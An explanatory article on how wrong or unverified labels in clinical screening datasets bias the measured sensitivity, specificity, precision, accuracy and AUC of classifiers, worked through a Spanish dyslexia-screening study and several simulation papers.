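# How label noise in clinical screening datasets distorts the measured accuracy of classifiers

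## What does it mean to say that a screening classifier is accurate?

Screening means testing people who have no diagnosis to find those who need a full examination. A screening test has to be cheap and quick because most people who take it are healthy. Researchers now build many such tests with machine learning. They train a program, called a classifier, on measurements of many people, such as photographs of the retina, recordings of speech, or clicks in a computer game. The trained classifier then either flags a new person as at risk or does not, based on the same kind of measurements.

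Researchers need to know who in their dataset has the target condition, the disease or disorder they want to detect, both to train a classifier and to score it. They rely on labels, which record whether each person has the condition. A label comes from a reference standard, which may be a biopsy, a clinician's diagnosis or a cut-off on a questionnaire. Reference standards vary in how often they are wrong, and in many datasets nobody applied one to the people recorded as healthy. Label noise is the disagreement between the labels and people's true conditions, and it can raise or lower the measured quality of a classifier. Explaining how requires the standard measures of quality, which can be calculated from a table in a dyslexia study in Spanish.

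### A fifteen-minute language game

Dyslexia is a neurobiological learning disorder that makes it hard to recognise words and to spell. Spanish spelling follows pronunciation closely, so the signs are milder than in English, and many Spanish speakers learn they might have dyslexia only after failing at school. Rello, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting risk of dyslexia with an online gamified test*, tried to find such children earlier with a game from the Dytective project. They recruited 3,644 Spanish speakers aged 7 to 17, of whom 392 had a professional diagnosis of dyslexia (the cases) and 3,252 did not (the controls).

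Each participant spent 15 minutes on 32 exercises. In the first ones, a child hears the name of a letter and has to hit it among similar-looking letters, as in Whac-A-Mole. In later exercises, the child rearranges the letters of a misspelt word or writes down dictated nonsense words. The software recorded six numbers per exercise, such as clicks, hits and misses, and the team added four background facts about each participant, for a total of 196 inputs.

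The classifier was a random forest of 200 decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions about the inputs and then votes. By default, a forest flags a person when at least half the vote is for flagging them. Rello and colleagues lowered the threshold to 24% of the vote because they considered it much worse to miss a child with dyslexia than to send a child without it to a specialist.

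They scored the forest by 10-fold cross-validation. They split the participants at random into ten groups, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every group had served once as the test. Each participant therefore got a verdict from a forest that had not learned from that participant's own data. These are the verdicts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with dyslexia | 316 | 76 | 392 |
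| No diagnosis | 684 | 2,568 | 3,252 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,644 | 3,644 |

### The measures, worked out

Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the classifier flags. Here it is 316 out of 392, or 80.6%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the classifier does not flag. Here it is 2,568 out of 3,252, or 79.0%. Each measure uses a single row of the table, so recruiting twice as many controls of the same kind would not have changed the expected value of either.

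Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the condition. The forest flagged 1,000 people and 316 of them had a diagnosis, so its precision is 31.6%. Of the 2,644 people it did not flag, 97.1% had no diagnosis.

Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of all verdicts that match the labels: 316 plus 2,568, out of 3,644, which is 79.1%.

Prevalence is the share of a population that has the condition. In this sample it is 392 out of 3,644, or 10.8%. It would be the same whatever test people took. In a study like this one, it also depends on how many cases and controls the researchers chose to recruit, although here it is close to the 10% that Rello and colleagues assume for the general population.

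Changing the threshold would change every measure except prevalence. At a lower threshold the forest flags more people, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that the classifier scores a random person with the condition above a random person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The forest's AUC was 0.873. AUC is useful for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't show how many children a school would have to refer, or how many it would miss, because those numbers depend on the threshold chosen.

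### Two values for the same precision

The paper gives the precision of this test as 79.3% in its main results and 79.7% in another table, not 31.6%.

The gap comes from weighting. A forest trained on this sample can do well by almost always predicting "no dyslexia". To prevent that, the team weighted the data so that the 392 cases counted for as much as the 3,252 controls, and the arithmetic shows that the weights carried over into the scores. Each case counts as about 8.3 controls, so the 316 flagged cases become the equivalent of 2,622, while the flagged controls remain 684. Dividing 2,622 by the total of 3,306 gives 79.3%, the published figure. The published accuracy of 79.8% is weighted in the same way, which makes it the simple average of sensitivity and specificity.

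Both values of precision are correct for some population. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p*,

precision = (*Se* × *p*) / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)).

The top line is the share of the population that the classifier flags rightly, and the bottom line is everyone it flags. Putting in the forest's 80.6% and 79.0% gives the following for every 1,000 people tested:

| Prevalence among those tested | Flagged, with dyslexia | Flagged, without | Precision |
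|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 403 | 105 | 79.3% |
| 20% | 161 | 168 | 48.9% |
| 10.8% (the study's sample) | 87 | 188 | 31.6% |
| 5% | 40 | 200 | 16.8% |

The published 79% therefore applies to a group in which half the people have dyslexia. Rello and colleagues expect such a group because they suppose that only people with learning problems will take the test and that these people make up about 20% of the population. If 10% of the population has dyslexia, and all of them are among the test takers, then half of the test takers have it. In support, the team notes that the test flags 51% of its public users.

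The argument fails once whole classes take the test. "la Caixa" Foundation (2026) has announced free access to Dytective for primary schools across Spain, and by late 2026 Change Dyslexia, the organisation that offers the tool, counted more than 5,700 schools in its community. A school that tests every pupil is close to the 10.8% row, where a flagged pupil has about a one in three chance of having dyslexia. That may be acceptable for a first step, since a false alarm leads to an appointment with a specialist, and Change Dyslexia tells schools that the programme does not replace a diagnosis. But a parent who reads "79% precision" will expect about four in five flagged pupils to have dyslexia.

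Better software has made little difference to this. *NEUROCOG-DysNet* (Sudha and Murali, 2026) combined seven classifiers on the same data and reached a sensitivity of 80.8% and a specificity of 81.9% on held-out participants. Precision was 34.8% at the sample's prevalence, and the paper calculates that it would drop to 12.1% in a population where 3% have dyslexia.

### The score for finding nobody

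A rule that calls every participant healthy is right for 3,252 of 3,644 participants, an accuracy of 89.2%, but its sensitivity is zero. The random forest is ten points less accurate, at 79.1%, yet far more useful, because it finds 316 of the 392 children the rule misses. Rello and colleagues give the 89.2% figure as their reason for weighting the classes.

Several later papers on the same public dataset still present accuracy as their main result. *Novel Ensemble Model Recommendation Approach for the Detection of Dyslexia* (AlGhamdi, 2022) recommends a model with an accuracy of 90%. When AlGhamdi compressed its 196 inputs into 43, the model scored exactly 89.20% under all six validation methods, most likely because it had stopped flagging anyone. For the uncompressed version, the paper reports an accuracy of 89.7%, a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.90. That precision and recall cannot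 be for detecting dyslexia, since they would imply an accuracy of nearly 99% on this sample. They presumably describe how well the model identified children without dyslexia.

Ahmad, Rehman and colleagues (2022), in *An Efficient Machine Learning-Based Feature Optimization Model for the Detection of Dyslexia*, report accuracy of up to 95% but give neither sensitivity nor precision. At 95% accuracy, the model would misclassify about 182 of 3,644 people. It could be missing anywhere from none of the children with dyslexia, if every error is a false positive, to 46% of them, if every error is a missed case.

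Fink and Fink (2025), in *A High-Accuracy Machine-Learning Approach for Dyslexia Screening Based on Gamified Interaction Data*, tested their models on 729 participants, 78 of whom had dyslexia. Classifying everyone as not having dyslexia would therefore be 89.3% accurate. Their final model was 88.34% accurate. They also report its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and the two figures together imply that it identified 40 of the 78 participants with dyslexia. One of its component models was more accurate, at 89.85%, but by the same calculation it identified only 21.

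The confusion also appears in a review. *Application of machine learning in early screening of children with dyslexia* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tabulates 25 studies and lists an accuracy of 89.2% for the Dytective study, which is the accuracy of a rule that labels every participant as not having dyslexia.

### Where the labels came from

The table's rows describe children's records, which may not match the children's actual conditions. Rello and colleagues found their cases through a public call to dyslexia centres and associations, and required a diagnosis by a registered professional. They recruited controls through schools, accepting children whose school records had never shown language problems. The paper does not mention examining the controls for dyslexia. The team also writes that "we do not know the ground truth accuracy of the professional diagnoses". Ground truth is the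 machine-learning term for what the labels are supposed to capture.

When the two groups are recruited by different rules, a classifier can also learn to recognise differences other than dyslexia. Sudha and Murali (2026), in *GRAPHOS re-examined*, found that 24.7% of participants with one entry in the dataset's native-language column had a diagnosis, against 5.7% of those with the other. They read the column as separating native from non-native speakers of Spanish, whereas the 2020 paper defines the second group as bilingual, with Spanish as one of the languages. A fourfold difference in dyslexia is implausible on either reading, and they attribute it to recruitment. Cases and controls cannot have been recruited entirely separately, since most of the participating organisations supplied both. Still, the four background columns alone gave an AUC of 0.724, and the 192 game measurements alone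 gave 0.744. Some of the accuracy measured on this dataset may therefore come from detecting how a child was recruited rather than whether the child has dyslexia.

The labels can also be wrong. If one of the 684 controls whom the forest flagged has undiagnosed dyslexia, the forest was right about that child, but the result appears in the table as an error. If one of the 2,568 controls it did not flag has undiagnosed dyslexia, the forest's mistake appears as a success. Measured accuracy is how often the classifier agrees with the labels, while true accuracy is how often it is right about the condition. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, calls the measured value "apparent" accuracy and points out that the textbook definitions of metrics such as sensitivity and precision assume a reference standard with no errors, and that even small errors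 in it can badly bias these metrics.

Three faults in the labels can drive measured and true accuracy apart, and the Dytective study is open to each of them.

*Unverified negatives* are people labelled as not having a condition who were never examined for it. All 3,252 of the study's controls appear to be unverified negatives. According to the study, far more people are estimated to have dyslexia than are diagnosed, and school records don't distinguish a child with dyslexia who has not yet failed at school from a child without it. Of the participants aged 7 and 8, 6.9% had a diagnosis, compared with 12.2% of those aged 12 to 17. This is consistent with missed cases among the younger children but doesn't prove them. *Dyslexia and Dysgraphia prediction* (2020), a study of 69 people, has the same problem, and acknowledges that most of its participants without dyslexia had never been tested by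 a clinician.

*Altered symptoms* are signs of a condition that therapy, training or medication has weakened or changed while the person still has the condition. Cases from dyslexia centres have probably had help there, and people who know they have dyslexia can learn ways to cope with it. A child with altered symptoms is correctly labelled as dyslexic but may play the game like a control.

*Inconsistent ground truth* arises when the label depends on who made it. Rello and colleagues note that professionals sometimes mistake dyslexia for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, or the reverse, and that between 18% and 42% of people with dyslexia have both. A different professional might have put some of the 392 cases in the other row. Foody cites research in other areas of medicine where expert interpreters disagreed on up to 25% of cases.

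## How do wrong labels change the measured numbers?

Five quantities determine how much wrong labels change a classifier's scores: the prevalence of the condition, *p*; the classifier's true sensitivity, *Se*, and true specificity, *Sp*; and the labels' sensitivity, *SeL*, and specificity, *SpL*. *SeL* is the share of people with the condition whom the dataset records as having it, and *SpL* is the share of people without the condition whom the dataset records as healthy. Researchers rarely know all five, but they can use plausible values to see where the bias comes from and how large it gets.

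The simplest calculation assumes that the classifier and the labels make independent errors. Among people with the condition, the classifier is then equally likely to flag those with wrong labels and those with right ones, and the same is true among people without the condition. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, considers this reasonable if the test and the reference standard work by different mechanisms. The assumption is less safe in dyslexia screening, because a spelling game and a specialist's reading assessment partly measure the same skills. It is still the right place to start, because it shows the effect of label errors that are unrelated to the classifier's own.

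### An example with 10,000 people

Suppose that 10% of 10,000 people have a condition, and that a classifier is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. The labels are 90% sensitive and 95% specific. So 100 of the 1,000 people with the condition have a healthy label, and 450 of the 9,000 people without it have a positive one. If errors are independent, the verdicts come out like this:

| True condition | Label | People | Flagged | Not flagged |
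|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it | Positive | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| Has it | Healthy | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Does not have it | Positive | 450 | 45 | 405 |
| Does not have it | Healthy | 8,550 | 855 | 7,695 |

The researchers who score the classifier see only the labels, not each person's true condition. They count 1,350 people as having the condition, and the classifier flagged 810 + 45 = 855 of them, so they report a sensitivity of 63.3%. They count 8,650 people as healthy, and the classifier left 7,705 of them unflagged, for a specificity of 89.1%. Of the 1,800 people it flagged, 855 have a positive label, for a precision of 47.5%. It agrees with the label for 8,560 people, for an accuracy of 85.6%.

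The true values are 90% for sensitivity, specificity and accuracy, and 50% for precision. Measured sensitivity is almost 27 points too low and measured specificity less than one point too low, although the classifier recognises both groups equally well.

### The formulas

With independent errors, measured sensitivity is

When the classifier's errors and the label errors are independent given a patient's true condition, the sensitivity measured against the noisy labels is (*p* × *Se* × *SeL* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *SpL*)) / (*p* × *SeL* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *SpL*)). Here *p* is the true prevalence of the condition, *Se* and *Sp* are the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity, and *SeL* and *SpL* are the sensitivity and specificity of the labels.

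The denominator of measured sensitivity is everyone with a positive label, which includes both people with the condition who are labeled correctly and healthy people who are mislabeled. The numerator is the part of that group that the classifier flags. It therefore includes healthy people who are both mislabeled and wrongly flagged, and the study counts them as successes.

Measured specificity has the same structure, with the two groups exchanged:

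If the classifier's errors and the label errors are independent given a patient's true disease status, the classifier's measured specificity is ((1 − *p*) × *Sp* × *SpL* + *p* × (1 − *Se*) × (1 − *SeL*)) / ((1 − *p*) × *SpL* + *p* × (1 − *SeL*)), where *p* is the true prevalence of the disease, *Se* and *Sp* are the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity, and *SeL* and *SpL* are the sensitivity and specificity of the labels.

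Sherwin defines specificity as the number of people labeled healthy whom the classifier does not flag, divided by the total number of people labeled healthy.

Measured precision has the same numerator as measured sensitivity, but its denominator is the proportion of people the classifier flags, *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*). Wrong labels do not change this denominator, because the classifier flags the same people whatever their labels.

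Measured accuracy adds up the ways in which a verdict and a label can agree, which are that both are right or both are wrong:

If the classifier's errors and the label errors are independent given the patient's true disease status, the expected measured accuracy is *p* × (*Se* × *SeL* + (1 − *Se*) × (1 − *SeL*)) + (1 − *p*) × (*Sp* × *SpL* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *SpL*)), where *p* is the true prevalence of the disease in the dataset, *Se* and *Sp* are the classifier's true sensitivity and specificity, and *SeL* and *SpL* are the sensitivity and specificity of the labels.

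A shorter way to write measured sensitivity makes its behaviour easier to see. Let α be the share of positive labels that are wrong, which is 450 out of 1,350, or one third, in the example. Then

measured sensitivity = (1 − α) × *Se* + α × (1 − *Sp*).

Two thirds of the labelled positives have the condition, and the classifier flags 90% of them. The other third are healthy, and it flags 10% of them. The measured sensitivity is the weighted average, 63.3%. Any useful classifier flags people with the condition more often than people without it, so mixing healthy people into the positive group always lowers this average. Specificity works the same way, with β, the share of healthy labels that are wrong, in place of α. In the example β is only 1.2%, so specificity hardly changes.

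So independent errors never make a useful classifier look more sensitive or more specific than it is, except by chance in a small sample. They can, however, make it look more precise. Measured precision equals true precision times *SeL*, plus (1 − true precision) times (1 − *SpL*). With the example's labels, a true precision of 50% is measured as 47.5%, but a true precision of 10% is measured as 13.5%, because some of the classifier's false alarms coincide with false positive labels. Measured and true precision are equal for these labels when true precision is one third.

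A dataset can have the right number of patients labeled diseased even when some of the labels are wrong. In Sherwin's worked example, a reference standard that is 90% sensitive and 85% specific labels 50 of 110 patients as diseased, when only about 45 are. Sherwin gives the number of misclassified patients as five, but that is only the net difference. About ten healthy patients are labeled positive and four or five sick ones are labeled negative, so about 14 labels are wrong. Both kinds of error damage the classifier's scores, even though they partly cancel in the count.

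Wrong labels can make a good test look worse than the reference standard it might replace. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) simulated a test that was 90% sensitive and 90% specific in a population where 30% had the disease. They scored it against a reference standard that was 80% sensitive and 70% specific. The formulas give a measured sensitivity of 52.7% and a measured specificity of 81.3% for this test. They drew 200 random samples at each of several sizes from 50 to 1,000 people, and the unadjusted sensitivity stayed more than ten points too low. A larger study only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

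### Why rare conditions suffer most from false positive labels

The example's labels are correct for 95% of healthy people and 90% of people with the condition. Yet nearly all the distortion comes from healthy people labelled positive, because there are nine healthy people for every person with the condition. Mislabelling 5% of the 9,000 healthy people adds 450 false positive labels to only 900 correct ones. Mislabelling 10% of the 1,000 people with the condition adds 100 false negative labels to 8,550 correct ones.

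The effect gets stronger as the condition gets rarer. In the next table, only the prevalence changes. The classifier and labels stay the same, and true sensitivity and specificity are 90% in every row.

| Prevalence | Positive labels that are wrong | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | True precision | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3% | 85.8% | 82.4% | 90.0% | 81.5% |
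| 20% | 18.2% | 75.5% | 87.9% | 69.2% | 63.8% |
| 10% | 33.3% | 63.3% | 89.1% | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| 5% | 51.4% | 48.9% | 89.6% | 32.1% | 32.3% |
| 1% | 84.6% | 22.3% | 89.9% | 8.3% | 12.1% |

At a prevalence of 1%, most people with a positive label are healthy. A classifier that misses one in ten cases would therefore appear to miss more than three quarters of them, and its precision would look better than it is.

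Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*. They simulated 10,000 radiology cases to study the effect of using a language model to extract labels from written reports. They gave the classifier perfect sensitivity and specificity, so every apparent mistake came from the labels. At a prevalence of 10%, with labels that caught every case but were only 90% specific, measured sensitivity was about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives the label specificity for this figure as 95%, but that would produce a measured sensitivity of 69%.) At a prevalence of 30%, measured sensitivity was at least 79.4%, even with labels that were only 90% sensitive and 90% specific.

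A perfect classifier's measured sensitivity equals the share of positive labels that are correct. A classifier whose errors are independent of the label errors can score higher only by also flagging healthy people, some of whom are wrongly labeled positive.

When almost everyone has the condition, the healthy group is small, and label errors lower measured specificity instead. Walker, Slipski and Natanzon (2025), in *Behavior of test specificity under an imperfect gold standard*, studied this in cancer research, where the condition was death and the test was an indicator of whether a patient had died. They simulated a perfect indicator and a reference standard that never recorded a living patient as dead but missed between 1% and 10% of deaths. The share of patients who had died ranged from 50% to 98%.

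With 98% of patients dead and 1% of deaths missing from the reference standard, the perfect indicator's measured specificity was just under 67%. Of every 1,000 patients, 20 are alive and 980 are dead, but the reference standard labels about ten of the dead as alive. The indicator correctly marks those ten as dead, and the study counts them as false alarms among the 30 patients labeled alive. If 50% of patients had been dead, the same reference standard would have lowered measured specificity by only one point.

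Walker and colleagues then examined real oncology datasets linked to the National Death Index, the US register of deaths. The measured specificity of a death indicator changed with the share of patients who had died, much as it had in the simulation. Researchers comparing two hospitals could therefore mistake a difference in death rates for a difference in the quality of the indicator.

Conditions screened for are usually rare, so positive labels deserve the most checking. In the Dytective dataset, forty mistaken diagnoses would make 10.2% of the positive labels wrong, while forty undiagnosed children in the much larger control group would make only 1.2% of the healthy labels wrong. The researchers chose the size of both groups, but this does not affect the calculation because α and β describe the groups as recruited.

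### What happens to the AUC

Wrong labels change the AUC in a simple way. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that if labels are wrong at random within each true group,

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5).

Wrong labels move a classifier's measured AUC closer to 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. The distance from 0.5 is multiplied by a factor that depends only on the share of wrong labels among the labeled positives and the share among the labeled negatives. In the example, the factor is 1 − 0.333 − 0.012 = 0.655, so a classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 has a measured AUC of 0.5 + 0.655 × 0.45, or about 0.80.

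The formula follows from the definition of the AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly drawn person with a positive label a higher score than a randomly drawn person with a healthy label. In 65.9% of such pairs, both labels are right, and the classifier ranks 95% of these pairs correctly. In 33.7%, exactly one label is wrong, so both people truly belong to the same group and the one with the positive label scores higher half the time. In the remaining 0.4%, both labels are wrong, so correct rankings count as mistakes and only 5% of pairs count as correct. The measured AUC is the weighted average of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, which is 0.795.

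If one classifier has a higher true AUC than another, its expected measured AUC is therefore also higher under random label noise. But the gap narrows. True values of 0.95 and 0.90 become 0.795 and 0.762, so a study needs more participants to tell the two classifiers apart. Menon and colleagues proved that random label noise also preserves the order of classifiers by balanced error, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. This is one argument for the weighted accuracy that Rello and colleagues published, which is one minus the balanced error.

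Plain accuracy lacks this property. In the example, the classifier and the rule that calls everyone healthy both have a true accuracy of 90%, but measured against the noisy labels, the classifier scores 85.6% and the rule scores 86.5%.

### The effect of five wrong labels in a hundred

McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, tested the common belief that a little error in the reference standard does no harm. They simulated 100 patients with a disease and 100 without it, gave each a test score, and then swapped a random 5% of the labels. They repeated the random swaps 100 times. These are the results for one test, with 95% confidence intervals:

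| | No wrong labels | 5% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.977 (0.960–0.993) | 0.940 (0.910–0.971) |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% (91.5–99.4) | 92.9% (85.8–97.1) |
| Specificity | 85.0% (76.5–91.4) | 79.4% (70.3–86.8) |
| Precision | 86.6% (78.9–92.3) | 81.2% (72.8–88.0) |

The drop here was four to six points, and with only 200 patients the intervals overlap. The same error rate would lower measured sensitivity much more in a screening population, where far fewer people have the disease than in this simulation, where half did. McHugh and colleagues conclude that an error rate of 5% or more can seriously understate a test's performance, and that the distortion is greater for better tests.

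Minimum standards for approval make this a practical problem. If a regulator requires a measured sensitivity of 99% and 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect test will score about 95% on average. McHugh and colleagues put the chance that it fails at more than 99.999%. The figure depends on the size of the trial. If each of 100 positive labels has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a perfect test would still pass about one time in 27, but in a large trial it would almost never pass.

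In a real trial of a blood test for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, measured accuracy also fell as patients with less certain diagnoses were included. The trial enrolled 447 critically ill patients, and three outside experts independently judged from the case records whether each patient had sepsis or an inflammation without infection. The test's AUC was 0.887 for the 290 patients on whom these experts and the hospital's own investigators all agreed. It was 0.852 for the 410 patients with a majority verdict, and 0.818 for all 447 patients, including those the researchers had to force into one group or the other.

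To test whether label noise could explain the decline, the team took the 290 clear patients and swapped labels at the rates implied by the experts' disagreements. The AUC was 0.839 with 4.8% of labels swapped and 0.815 with 7.5% swapped, both close to the observed values. These results are consistent with label noise causing the decline but do not prove it. Patients on whom every expert agrees are probably also the most typical, and a test would do better on them even against perfect labels. Some of the team worked for Immunexpress, the company behind the test, and so had an interest in finding that the test was underrated.

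Patients with pneumonia or another infection of the lower airways provide a slightly better check. The experts disagreed about them so often that the team estimated 14.4% of their labels were wrong. Most of these patients had sepsis, so missed cases made up a large part of the small negative group. The AUC was only 0.67, close to the 0.68 that the simulation had predicted. Among the 45 patients with these infections on whom the experts agreed, the AUC was 0.87, so the test itself does not seem to work badly on lung infections. But with so few patients, the interval ran from 0.71 to 1.00.

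### When the classifier shares the labels' mistakes

All these results assume independent errors. Without that assumption, noise can push a score in either direction. When a person's label is wrong, the classifier's wrong answer counts as correct and its right answer counts as an error. So whatever the pattern of errors, measured accuracy is too high if the classifier is wrong about more than half of the mislabelled people, and too low if it is right about more than half of them.

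In the 10,000-person example, 550 people have a wrong label. The classifier is right about 495 of them, which are counted as errors, and wrong about 55, which are counted as correct. The net loss of 440 correct answers puts measured accuracy at 85.6%, 4.4 points below the true 90%.

A classifier that repeats the labels' mistakes flags the 900 people with the condition who are labeled positive, misses the 100 who are labeled healthy, and flags the 450 healthy people who are wrongly labeled positive. Because it agrees with every label, its measured sensitivity, specificity, precision and AUC are all perfect. Its true sensitivity is 90%, the same as the labels', and its true precision is 66.7%.

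Most real cases lie somewhere between independent errors and complete agreement. Chavoshi and colleagues calculated how far the overlap can move a score for a classifier that is 80% sensitive and 80% specific, with labels of 90% and 90% and a prevalence of 30%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated a moderate correlation with the same test and labels. In that setting, the share of people whom the classifier and the labels both get wrong decides the result:

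| People whom both get wrong | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the least possible) | 61.8% | 74.2% | 70% |
| 2% (independent errors) | 67.6% | 77.3% | 74% |
| 5% | 76.5% | 81.8% | 80% |
| 7% (the simulated correlation) | 82.4% | 84.8% | 84% |
| 10% (every wrong label) | 91.2% | 89.4% | 90% |

The true value is 80% in every cell. Chavoshi and colleagues report a best-case sensitivity of 81.6% and specificity of 95.2%, but counting the people in their set-up gives the 91.2% and 89.4% shown here. Their worst-case figures match the count.

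The middle row shows why the direction of the bias is hard to guess. When the classifier and the labels are both wrong on 5% of people, measured accuracy happens to be correct, but measured sensitivity is too low and measured specificity is too high. *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test accuracy* disputes some writers' assumption that positively correlated errors always make a test look better than it is. Correlation always raises agreement with the labels, but the test looks better than it is only if this increase exceeds the agreement lost to wrong labels.

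When a condition is rare, measured sensitivity may fall short of the classifier's true sensitivity no matter how much the classifier's errors overlap with the label errors. Chavoshi and colleagues simulated a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity at a prevalence of 10%. Once the specificity of the labels fell to 94% or less, no pattern of overlap could bring measured sensitivity up to 95%, because the labels then had more false positives than the classifier did.

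Label errors and classifier errors can be correlated for ordinary reasons. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study that scored chest CT scans for COVID-19 against a single laboratory test for the virus and found a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 25%. The laboratory test can be negative early in the illness. An infected patient with a negative test and a suspicious scan counts as a false alarm, which lowers measured specificity. An infected patient with a negative test and a clear scan counts as a correct negative, although both methods missed the disease. The researchers who ran the study acknowledged that its sensitivity may be too high and its specificity too low.

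The overlap is more direct when the test helps produce the label, which methodologists call incorporation bias. Pavlou and colleagues give the example of a study of X-rays and CT scans for detecting blocked shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain. The reference standard was the surgeon's decision to operate, which surgeons made after looking at the scans.

McHugh and colleagues say that shared bias rarely inflates a score. That may hold for a blood test developed without reference to one panel's diagnoses, but it is harder to accept for machine learning, where developers usually train and score the classifier on labels from the same source. Systematic mistakes in the training labels, unlike random ones, give the classifier a pattern to learn. If schools tend to overlook children with dyslexia who read slowly but get good marks, those children enter the dataset as controls, and the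 classifier can learn that their way of playing the game means "no dyslexia". The study then counts that verdict as correct for each of these children. Clinicians and classifiers also both tend to miss mild cases, so their mistakes overlap even without shared training labels.

Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone which situation a study is in. A much weaker classifier, scored against perfect labels in a population with a prevalence of 13.5%, would get exactly the example's measured sensitivity of 63.3% and specificity of 89.1%. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, show that the problem remains even when researchers have every measurement of every participant and the labels are wrong at random. Different combinations of label error rates and true groups can produce identical data, unless the researchers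 assume something about how the measurements differ between the groups. Calculating the true scores from the measured ones therefore requires such an assumption or outside evidence of how often the labels are wrong.

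## What happens when people labelled healthy were never examined?

A positive label usually means that a teacher or a relative noticed something, the family looked for help, and a professional made a diagnosis. A healthy label often means only that none of this has happened. The Dytective controls at least had clean school records. Researchers who recruit online typically have even less evidence, because they ask volunteers whether they have the condition and record a "no" as healthy. In screening programmes, clinicians often examine only the people who test positive, so the test determines who gets a reliable label.

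Machine-learning researchers call such a dataset positive-unlabelled. The known cases are real, and everyone else is a mixture of healthy people and undiagnosed cases. In the notation above, *SpL* is 100%, α is zero, and β, the share of healthy labels that are wrong, is above zero.

Every flagged person with a positive label has the condition, and some flagged people with a healthy label may have it too. Measured precision therefore cannot exceed true precision in the group tested. Measured sensitivity may be higher or lower than true sensitivity, because it covers only the cases that somebody found, and the classifier may do better or worse on the others.

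### Hidden cases among the Dytective controls

Nobody knows how many of the 3,252 controls in the 2020 study have dyslexia. If, hypothetically, 5% did, that would be 163 people. That is about the share among undiagnosed pupils in an ordinary school where 10% of all pupils have dyslexia and half of those have a diagnosis, because 5 of every 95 undiagnosed pupils would then have it. The true share among these controls may be lower, since the team accepted only children with clean school records.

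The hidden cases change how many of the forest's 684 apparent false alarms were correct, and that depends on how many of the 163 it flagged:

| Share of the 163 hidden cases flagged | Number flagged | True precision | True sensitivity | True specificity | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (like the diagnosed cases) | 130 | 44.6% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 81.8% |
| 40% (milder cases) | 65 | 38.1% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 78.2% |
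| 21% (like the other controls) | 34 | 35.0% | 63.1% | 79.0% | 76.5% |
| *Measured against the labels* | | *31.6%* | *80.6%* | *79.0%* | *79.1%* |

If the hidden cases play the game like the diagnosed ones, the published sensitivity is right and precision is higher than measured, because 130 of the forest's apparent false alarms were people with dyslexia. If the hidden cases are milder and the forest flags only 40% of them, precision is still higher than measured, but sensitivity falls by 12 points, because the forest would have missed 174 of 555 people with dyslexia instead of 76 of 392. A school would also have less reason to trust a negative result, since 6.6% of the 2,644 people the forest did not flag would have dyslexia, compared with 2.9% based on the labels.

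True sensitivity is a weighted average. In this scenario 71% of the people with dyslexia have a diagnosis, so

true sensitivity = 0.71 × (sensitivity for diagnosed cases) + 0.29 × (sensitivity for hidden cases).

The study measured only the first of the two sensitivities, and there are good reasons to expect the second to be lower. Children with obvious difficulties are more likely to be diagnosed, and the clean-record rule excluded controls whose difficulties had already shown up at school. The forest was also trained on these labels, so it would have learned to treat the hidden cases as healthy. But some children with severe dyslexia may be undiagnosed because nobody sent them to a specialist, and undiagnosed children have probably had less help that could improve their play. Only examining some of the controls could show whether the second sensitivity is lower. Without that, the 31.6%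 is best read as a lower bound on precision in this sample, and the 80.6% as the sensitivity for children whose dyslexia has already been diagnosed.

### When the test decides who is examined

In the Dytective study, the diagnoses came before the game, so the random forest's predictions had no influence on the labels. In many screening studies, the test comes first, and its result determines who gets the reference standard, or which one they get. The resulting distortion is called verification bias.

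*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) describes two forms of verification bias. In partial verification, some people never get the reference standard, and those who tested negative are the most likely to miss it. If the researchers leave these people out of the calculation, measured sensitivity is too high and measured specificity too low. In differential verification, people who miss the first reference standard get a different one, which can make measured accuracy too high or too low.

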